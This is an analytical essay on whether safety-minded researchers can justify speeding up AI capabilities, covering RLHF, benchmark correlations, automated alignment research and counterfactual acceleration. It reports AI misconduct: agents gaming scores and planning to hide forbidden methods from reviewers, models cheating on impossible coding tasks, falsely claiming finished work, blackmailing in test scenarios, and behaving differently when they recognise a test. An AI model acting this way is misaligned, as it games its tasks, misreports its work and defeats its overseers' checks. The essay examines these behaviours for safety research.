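# Can speeding up AI capabilities be justified by its effects on safety work and on investment?

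## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field believe that future AI systems could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. Some of them nevertheless do research that makes AI more capable, or work for the companies that build it. They argue that safety researchers need capable systems to study, that others would have made the same advances anyway, and that faster progress now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. Critics answer that such work brings the danger closer, mainly because it draws money and competitors into AI development.

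A job-seeker described the dilemma in a comment on Nate Soares's LessWrong post *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). The job-seeker wanted to work on AI safety but was finding such jobs hard to get outside the United States, and was thinking of joining an AI company to learn and perhaps contribute to safety later. Working as a research scientist on GPT-5 at OpenAI clearly counted as making AI more powerful. It was less clear whether other jobs did, such as building OpenAI's web pages, running infrastructure for a smaller developer like Cohere, working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or joining a firm that has no models of its own and earns money for OpenAI by using OpenAI's. One reply advised the job-seeker to build applications of existing AI and stay away from the most advanced models, which ruled out even web design for a company advancing them.

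In this debate, the *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Capabilities research* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. *Safety research* is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and *alignment research* is the part meant to make them do what people intend. *Acceleration* means bringing forward the date when AI reaches a given level of ability. People measure it in days, weeks or years, and often call it "burning timelines".

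These definitions overlap because capabilities research is defined by its effect and safety research by its purpose, so one project can be both. The standard example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers the raters will prefer, and they then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the second one. Researchers who worried about alignment did much of the early work on RLHF. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, writes in his critical history *What just happened?* (2026) that it was also very good for the product. He quotes OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, which reported that raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF,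 has defended the work as a sensible step for alignment.

How much a few weeks of acceleration matters depends partly on how close dangerous systems are. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years. He thought that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they had since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade earlier. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as his beliefs, not a model's output. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, attributes a recent speed-up in general progress largely to letting models spend more computation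 on each answer. Money is also plentiful. By the figures Ngo cites, five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production.

### Three kinds of involvement

Arguments about "working on capabilities" often run together three situations that call for different defences.

One kind is capabilities work for its own sake, where a researcher deliberately builds a stronger model. Soares, then a leading figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked everyone doing it directly and on purpose to stop. He argued that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before anyone understands how it works would kill everybody. He thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, so he was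 not asking for a permanent halt. In the meantime, he suggested that people interested in the subject study why modern AI works as well as it does, alongside others who promise not to use what they learn to push the frontier.

Soares exempted safety work that improves capabilities as a side effect. When a commenter asked how to treat a research plan that would help safety but also advance capabilities, he answered that much alignment research is probably entangled with capabilities. He added that some people weigh the two differently than he would, but that the request was not aimed at them. Another commenter objected that this excused everyone, because no reader would think of himself as the villain. Soares had already granted that some people will pass off capabilities research as alignment work, but he thought the request worth making because plenty of others push the frontier openly.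 That seems right, but it leaves the request with little force for a safety-minded researcher, whose choice of work already reflects concern about catastrophe and who can nearly always name a safety purpose.

Commenters under the same post disagreed about whether an outsider could check such a claim. One proposed measuring a model's general abilities and its safety properties before and after an intervention to see which changed. By that standard, the commenter said, research on making models more transparent had produced almost no gain in capabilities. Others doubted that the two could be separated so cleanly, because tools that show developers what a model is computing also help engineers debug it and build better systems. Their example was Hyena Hierarchy, a model design that promised to handle much longer texts and whose paper cited Anthropic's research on the inner workings of language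 models. The citation is weak evidence that the design depended on that research. Still, the proposed test has a gap, since it measures what a method does to one model and misses what other people later build from the published idea.

In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project let a language model browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers John Schulman, a senior researcher, presenting it as alignment work because a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers with alignment motives joined the project. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which, as Ngo understands it, took over much of its code. This account is Ngo's recollection, supported by an unnamed member of the team, and he uses it to argue for a position: he thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. In *Did the alignment community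 underestimate its power* (2026), he lists alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research among the field's continuing mistakes, and singles out attempts to build automated alignment researchers.

The question also covers jobs of any kind at frontier companies. An engineer who maintains OpenAI's website does no capabilities research but helps earn the revenue that pays for it. A member of an oversight board may slow the company down. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which oversees the company, he wrote that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One commenter on his statement thought any technical role at OpenAI was unethical, because the company would turn the work into capabilities progress, but found a board seat defensible.

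*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) describes a near-consensus in the alignment community that people who worry about AI risk should leave capabilities work. The post opposes this advice and argues that nearly all such individual withdrawal does more harm than good.

### Why the safety field did not simply oppose the work

Outsiders find it odd that people working on AI safety and people advancing AI capabilities belong to the same community. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point publicly early on, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2022). He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists formed one happy community, in which Exxon and Shell did "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace did "fossil fuel safety", and they all went to the same parties. He thought AI in 2022 looked much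 like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies. Safety advocates had also helped to start the leading developers. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, and a group of OpenAI safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from people convinced by its safety pitch.

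Alexander then explained why the AI safety field did not behave like environmentalists. He argued that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that felt shame, which would give the lead to developers who cared less. He described the choice as one between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. He said that the dates were invented and that the answer might change if the delay were thirty years instead of four. He also thought the field's alliance with the companies was worth keeping, because they paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Open hostility might turn AI researchers, from whom the field has to recruit, against it.

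A reply on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, also titled *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, gave as a further reason that both camps want a technological utopia and expect AI to be the best tool for building it. Environmentalists and oil companies share no comparable goal. The comparison therefore does more to explain why the arrangement looks strange than to show that it is wrong.

Four months after Alexander, Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons she had heard against trying to slow AI. Alexander's points about rivals and allies were on her list. So were the claims that a delay would only postpone the end by a few years, that worldwide coordination is unrealistic, that regulators are too ignorant to help, and that advanced AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes. Several reasons went further and favoured speed or capabilities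 work outright:

- Faster work now may make progress smoother, so that no single party shoots ahead and people have a truer idea of what AI can do when they make decisions about it.
- Safety research may go better with more advanced systems at hand. If the field can slow AI only by a limited amount, it should then save the slowing for later.
- If something such as the money available for hardware grows at its own pace, a push now may force slower progress afterwards. Powerful AI would arrive at the same date, with more of the wait spent alongside informative systems.
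- Capabilities work may train people for safety research, and may put someone who cares about safety in the room when a company makes its choices.

Grace thought that nearly all of these could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis of any of them. She was most sceptical about being in the room. If AI systems will have unacceptable values whoever builds them, the sentiments of the person who switches one on hardly matter, so long as the person does switch it on. (She would still pay a lot to be there, she added.)

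Much of Grace's list, and nearly all of Alexander's case, consists of reasons not to obstruct other people. A capabilities researcher needs a stronger conclusion to justify speeding up AI. Someone may believe that a campaign against OpenAI would backfire, or that China would ignore American rules, and still have no reason to speed up AI herself. Grace observed that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already a popular principle among people who dismissed the idea of slowing it down.

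### The account of gains and losses

A researcher who does want to justify acceleration needs some version of this sum:

*net effect = gain to safety research + value of time regained later − value of time lost now − harm from added money and competitors*

One side of the comparison is measured in weeks and the other in scientific understanding, so weighing them requires a common measure. The obvious candidate is the change in the probability of catastrophe.

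*Gain to safety research* is whatever the work teaches about making AI safe or about how dangerous it is. *Time lost now* is how much the work speeds up AI capabilities. Grace argues that time is valuable because safety and policy work continue, relations between countries shift, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. *Time regained later* is any slowdown that follows because the earlier acceleration used up an overhang, meaning unused hardware, money or known methods that would otherwise allow a sudden jump. A week now and a week later may differ in value. If safety researchers learned three times as much from a week with near-dangerous systems as from a week today, one week regained later would make up for three weeks lost now.

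The last entry covers effects that depend on how other people respond. An impressive result can raise *total spending*, all the money that investors, companies and governments put into AI in a given period. It can also strengthen *race dynamics*, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take more risk because its rivals do. These effects don't appear in the researcher's own output, but both may be larger than any that do.

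Every entry is a *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or project. Its size depends largely on *replaceability*, the extent to which others would have done the same work soon afterwards. A commenter on Soares's post gave the example of ARC Evals, a research group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. The group's published description of its tests may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that uses GPT-4 to pursue a goal by itself. But plenty of others were already building such programs, so the commenter thought the tests had sped up this work by a few weeks at most, while their benefits seemed quite strong.

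The same commenter sketched a more general plan. If it fails, it shortens the time left by some amount. If it works, it gets a tenth of the way to an aligned AGI, and there is also a 20% chance that it adds time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. If regulation would add a year, a 20% chance of it adds about ten weeks on average. The plan then gains time overall if it uses up less than that, and the research progress is an extra benefit. If regulation would add only a month, the limit falls to about six days.

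Small changes in such guesses reverse the answer, which makes it easy to cheat. A commenter under Ngo's history complained of "accounting fraud", in which people take credit for benefits that would not have occurred without them but excuse harms because someone else would have caused them anyway. A consistent estimate considers what would have happened otherwise for both the benefits and the harms. If a rival would have published the same method two months later, the researcher caused two months of acceleration and also brought any safety benefit of the method forward by only two months.

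Ngo doubts that anyone in the field, himself included, can do this calculation reliably, so he declines to say whether acceleration has been bad for the world. He would rather judge people by whether their work keeps producing the opposite of its stated aim. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check, disagreed in a reply to him. He accepted that alignment progress almost inevitably speeds up commercial use, and agreed that he should change course if work like his had made matters worse. But he saw no way to reach that conclusion without weighing the acceleration against the good the work did.

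## Whether safety research needs more capable AI

Safety-minded researchers who work on capabilities usually point to what safety research gains from it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The failures that matter most appear only in capable systems.
2. Researchers learn more by studying those failures in real systems than by reasoning about them in advance.
3. Safety researchers must help to build such systems, because waiting for others to build them would cost too much.

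Someone can accept the claims about where failures appear and how best to study them without having a reason to speed AI up, because they could wait for OpenAI or Google to release a stronger model and study that. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the claim that the drawbacks of waiting are too great.

### Christiano's case for RLHF

The main test case is Paul Christiano's research on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, which he defended in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015 he had believed that training on human judgements, perhaps with AI helping the judges, was the simplest plausible route to alignment. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people often cannot tell what an action will lead to, and because a model might behave well in training and later do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. But most machine learning researchers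 he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, rejected the idea because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in these deeper difficulties. Christiano wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start working on its flaws.

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with synthetic feedback, where an algorithm stands in for the human rater. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him to use real people from the start, and the first project went surprisingly well. That summer Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried the method on a language model of an older design, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. He planned to have a proper language-model version by mid-2018 and hoped to have a prototype of *amplification*, in which a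 person splits a hard question into parts and hands them to AI assistants, by the end of that year. Both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. He set up a larger team in 2018. It built a good deal of infrastructure for working with large models while other OpenAI staff were developing GPT-2, and finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team and refined RLHF until it seemed ready for use in products, and Ryan Lowe led the group that added it to them. Other team members studied simple tasks that people could do only if AI helped them with the parts. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

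Christiano argues that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time, and he thinks alignment researchers can do little about the harder problems until they have implemented basic solutions such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A warning that RLHF would fail in some speculative way persuades few people if nobody has built it or seen the failure. Building it also tests whether the warning is right. For example, Christiano regards it as an open empirical question whether deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He writes that the existing arguments make it plausible but cannot justify 90% confidence over 50%. That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer experiments to further argument, at least for questions that an experiment can answer safely.

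Practical expertise is another benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks this judgement comes from people with little experience of making such things work, and that some of the plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. Debate and similar proposals also reuse the main component of RLHF, the model that predicts raters' preferences. Christiano fears that if the alignment community avoided every problem whose solution makes AI useful, it would have no engineers who could carry out its plans. He considers the harm from his work small by comparison, guessing that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

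In the comments on the post, however, Christiano found one objection compelling. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He wrote that safety researchers "could have just waited" for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected debate and task decomposition to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, but by his estimate he was off by a factor of about 100.

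This admission supports the claim that some safety research needs capable models, because these techniques required much larger models than Christiano had. It also undermines the claim that waiting does too much harm. He had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and he valued doing it early because that let people start on the next step. If the next step could not succeed until models had grown a hundredfold, much of the head start was wasted. The field still has the expertise it gained, along with any benefit from using RLHF instead of the cruder fixes he thinks developers would otherwise have used. Nobody could have known the necessary size in 2017, so the admission does not show that his choice was unreasonable then. But before speeding anything up, later researchers can ask whether existing models are capable enough for the safety work they hope to do next.

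If existing models are too weak for safety research, the same argument can tempt researchers to build bigger ones. Christiano thought there was a more serious case that safety-motivated people had caused harm by helping to train language models than that RLHF itself had.

### Leaving safety work for the last stage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "endgame safety" for safety work that people put off until they are working with AGI algorithms that could escape control. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, he accepts that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can look for bugs in AGI source code before the code exists. But he rejects two conclusions that people draw from the importance of endgame safety.

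One argument for speeding up AI capabilities is that the endgame should come as soon as possible so that the important safety work can begin. Byrnes compares this to putting every alignment and strategy researcher into hibernation for some years and then waking them. He thinks they would do better to work through those years and do the endgame research as well. When a commenter complained that hardly anyone believed this crude version, Byrnes added a more careful one, in which an earlier endgame might also be slower and safer. He still disagreed, because it requires guessing which obstacles AI developers and safety researchers will meet, and in what order.

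Byrnes disputes the other conclusion, that the field should save its resources for late-stage researchers because they will be better placed than today's. Those researchers will know more about how AGI works and may have test results from early versions, but they will also be in a hurry, because someone less careful will probably deploy AGI if they do not. Hiring ten times as many people will not get most tasks done ten times as fast. Clearing up confused concepts and persuading sceptics takes years, and building tools or training recruits can also be slow. Early ideas can influence which kind of AGI people build, whereas a safer design proposed late would have to catch up with a project near completion.

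Byrnes adds that a team can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. A team whose prototype deceives people might train it until they no longer catch it deceiving them, or might discover that their whole approach is wrong and have no time to start again. This is a serious problem for the claim that studying real failures beats reasoning in advance. Even if researchers learn more from a month with a dangerous prototype than from a month of theory, they may have very few months with one.

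Byrnes does not show that safety researchers could manage without any capabilities progress. A commenter who agreed with him thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment research would eventually have stalled, because researchers need systems to test their methods on and some evidence of what AGI will look like. But the commenter believed the field was very far from that point. Capabilities have advanced a great deal since that comment, so a shortage of systems to study is even less likely now.

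Another commenter wanted researchers to discuss dangerous ideas freely, since engineers cannot solve a problem they aren't allowed to talk about. Byrnes replied by imagining a secret essential both to building AGI and to some promising alignment idea. He said somebody would publish the secret sooner or later, so the alignment researcher could wait until then to pursue the idea and work on other problems in the meantime. Defenders of capabilities work often say that others would have done it anyway, but if others will soon build the system, safety researchers don't need to build it themselves.

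The comments also contain a better argument for hurrying. If AI systems do most research in the last years before AGI, the outcome may depend on how much of that work goes to safety. When the commenter wrote, perhaps three companies had the strongest models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety, so a naive estimate was that a third of the automated research would be safety research. If two large technology companies and three startups caught up over the next two years, the share might fall to an eighth. The argument assumes that AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust. It also assumes that hurrying wouldn't bring competitors in sooner, which it would if impressive models attract them.

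### Fixing the faults that people can see

Fixing a safety problem may lead companies to release AI sooner. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, generalizes this concern in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system before it is solved, and *illegible* if it is so obscure or easy to overlook that they may well deploy the system anyway. Dai argues that solving legible problems has low or even negative value, because it removes a reason to delay deployment and so leaves less time to solve illegible ones. The argument came to him when he tried to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

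Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists examples, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while respecting safety constraints, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. A stronger model seems unlikely to reveal most of these in a laboratory. If Dai is right about their importance, some of the most important failures are not confined to capable systems.

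RLHF is an obvious example for Dai's argument because it removed faults that any user could see. Christiano had already answered a related complaint, that RLHF covers up problems researchers would otherwise fix properly. He replied that researchers can still train models without it, or use weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. He also thought that developers without RLHF would hide the same faults with cruder methods. His reply addresses whether researchers can still study the deeper faults, but not Dai's question of whether companies will wait for them to finish.

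Dai also restated Christiano's position in his own terms. Some less legible problems, such as aligning systems that people can no longer evaluate, may require solving more legible ones first, so a researcher has to start with current models. Dai asked in reply whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

One commenter preferred the more direct objection that fixes for legible problems often make illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the central example. The commenter distrusted any argument that a good change is bad because of how other people will respond to it. Dai pointed out that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form. A more capable model also causes harm when other people deploy it before it is safe or fail to secure it.

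Dai's argument works only if leaders hold back a product because of a fault they understand. If competition would push them to release it anyway, fixing the fault makes the product safer for users without bringing the release forward. Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, which favours experiments that expose hidden faults in capable models. But he warns that further work on a problem can become harmful once the problem is legible, and that people and organisations tend to carry on out of momentum.

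### Improving safety without improving capabilities

If safety researchers could make AI safer without making it more capable, they would not have to accept faster progress in capabilities. *Differential progress* in safety means improving the safety of AI systems by more than their general abilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) judge safety research mainly by the balance between the two. They warn that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire by also increasing capabilities. They advise researchers to report how a method affects both, and to look for methods that improve safety without general capability gains.

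They also think people can do useful safety work before strong AI exists. The designers of many early internet protocols left security out, and the internet is still less secure than it could have been. One of their examples of such early work is anomaly detection, software that notices when a system meets unfamiliar conditions or behaves strangely. It helps operators today, and they suggest it might one day help detect deception by AI.

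To find out which safety research is separate from capabilities, Hendrycks and others turned to measurement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether models that are more capable also score better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to track progress. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the results on a common scale in a table *B*, with one row per model, they found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component (*PC₁*). Each model *i* then received a single score:

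*capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ*

This capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the rankings correlated. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

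| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, with AI models as judges | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
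| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models' answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Match between a model's confidence and its accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. Benchmarks like those at the top of the table make this easy, because a company can raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. In the results at the bottom, more capable models were more sycophantic, so further scaling was unlikely to solve the problem by itself. This partly supports the claim that important failures appear in capable systems, although researchers could already measure sycophancy in the chat models of 2024.

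The correlations are less informative about individual research projects. Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods for supervising very capable AI, a field that includes debate, tend to be repackaged ways of improving capabilities. But a test that can't compare the safety of different models may still be useful for testing a method on one of them. Their example is the Brier score, which penalises a model for being wrong and for misjudging how likely it is to be right. The score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

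Later studies make the distinction between safety and capability look less stable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models tend to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a test of alignment.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models, so a small sample could easily have misled the researchers. The headline score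 was also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. The same study compared 21 models in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found distinct from capability also don't all measure one thing called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed their data and compared several of these benchmarks with each other. Many were barely related, apart from three tests of resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers can therefore improve some kinds of safety without making AI more capable, but success with one kind is little evidence of success with the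 others.

### Strong models as safety researchers

By 2026, safety researchers were also using capable models to do the research. In April, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), on whether AI could speed up alignment research as it was already speeding up the development of new models. Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and reports that they outperformed human researchers. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

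The most detailed results came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five copies worked on each failure in parallel. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the copy tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data and from copying a stronger model's answers. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

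*share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

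That contest favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. In a cleaner test, some of the agents started from a human idea, and this did not improve their results.

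In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten failures.

In these experiments a strong model does the research work, which gives safety researchers a reason to want strong AI that Christiano's defence of RLHF did not rely on. The failures appeared in models with between two and seven billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. That weakens the claim that researchers need capable systems to find important failures, at least for the kinds that benchmarks already measure. The experiments also give little support to the claim that safety researchers must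 help to build capable systems. Anthropic published the code, so outsiders who pay for access to a strong model can run most of this research. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour for each agent. Only the experiment on the unfinished Opus model required access from inside the company.

Strong models may also help capabilities research more than safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would cause serious harm, but they cannot safely deploy it to find out, so they must judge from indirect evidence. Irving, who started OpenAI's language-model RLHF team in 2018 and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute, is a co-author. Chen and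 colleagues also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to obtain. In their study, they rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they did not reject methods that raised those scores, which is the side effect that concerned Hendrycks and Mazeika.

### What has become harder

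More capable models have given researchers failures to study. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of cases. They worry more about errors that nobody catches. When developers train AI systems that do research to produce work people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that lets the model recognize the test. In most sciences later experiments would correct such errors, but with a dangerous system the correction might come only after deployment. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that learning from real failures stops being safe at the capability level where it would matter most.

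Testing has already missed serious problems. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It still finds it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour before release. This is harder when models recognise a test, and Chen and colleagues, in their work on the unfinished Opus model, rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

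Safety researchers also depend on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Chen and colleagues used a second AI system to search 1,601 records of their agents' work, including this reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others had built training data that imitated the benchmark or planned how to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer, and some wrote these intentions down. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not. Researchers who put off studying deception until those models exist could then find it harder to detect than it is today.

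## How much one group of researchers can speed up AI

Whether a gain to safety research is worth the time lost depends on how much time is lost. People who defend capabilities work often argue that it loses almost no time, because somebody else would have done the same work. That argument is sound only if the others would have done it at about the same time.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Suppose AI reaches some level of ability on date *T*, and would have reached it on date *T′* if a certain project had never existed. The project's counterfactual effect on timing is the difference between the dates:

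*acceleration = T′ − T*

If the advance would have happened anyway, then it would have come at some date *T′* without the project. That is true whether the gap between *T* and *T′* is a week or ten years, and the project made no difference to timing only if the two dates are the same.

Replaceability works the same way for a single discovery. If one team publishes a method in March, and a rival would have published it or an equivalent in September, the replacement delay is six months. The team is fully replaceable only if the delay is zero. Publishing the method six months early may not speed up AI as a whole by six months. If nobody can use the method until larger models arrive in December, having it in March rather than September doesn't in itself speed AI up. But the rival team now has six months free, and whatever it works on instead may arrive early too. So a researcher still speeds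 the field up a little by adding to its workforce, even if someone else was about to make each of their discoveries.

A product that looks inevitable in hindsight can go unbuilt for months after its main component goes on sale, as ChatGPT did. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive recalls that outside developers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI made ChatGPT. He had assumed that one of them would build a chat product. OpenAI kept urging them to try, but nobody quite did, so the company built one itself. OpenAI's own rules may explain part of the delay, since a commenter under the transcript recalled that the company had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

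Christiano and a critic argued about how replaceable RLHF was in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had written that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that people would have developed it. The critic replied that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half), and that no other capabilities laboratory had set up its own RLHF system in that time. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that he thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could talk to it directly, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have done nearly as well. Without ChatGPT, he expected people to have noticed how good language models had become by around the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so even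 his account implies a delay of about that length in public awareness.

Christiano also complained that his critic's way of assigning credit would make the causes of the AI boom add up to far more than 100%. He wrote that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the unexpected success of the Transformer all mattered, but that together they can explain only 100% of the variation in AI investment. This is a fair warning against crediting the whole boom to each cause, but counterfactual effects do not have to add up to 100%. If a product needs two inventions, each inventor can truthfully claim all of it, because removing either invention removes the product. Removing one changes nothing if the other would have been enough by itself.

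### The published guesses

Only a few people have put numbers on the acceleration, and they present them as guesses. Christiano gave his in a footnote he added to his RLHF post long after writing it. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language-model training as well as RLHF, put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He put the speed-up during those years at a few tenths of a percent. This fits his estimate of a few days' acceleration, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He wrote that this is in some sense a big acceleration for one person, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it.

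Christiano gave a similar estimate for groups in a LessWrong discussion about how much safety research advances capabilities as a side effect. He thought that adding 10% more people to capabilities work would probably speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers crowd one another and progress depends so much on computing power. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to side effects on capabilities, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument from general considerations and said the facts of a particular case could overturn it.

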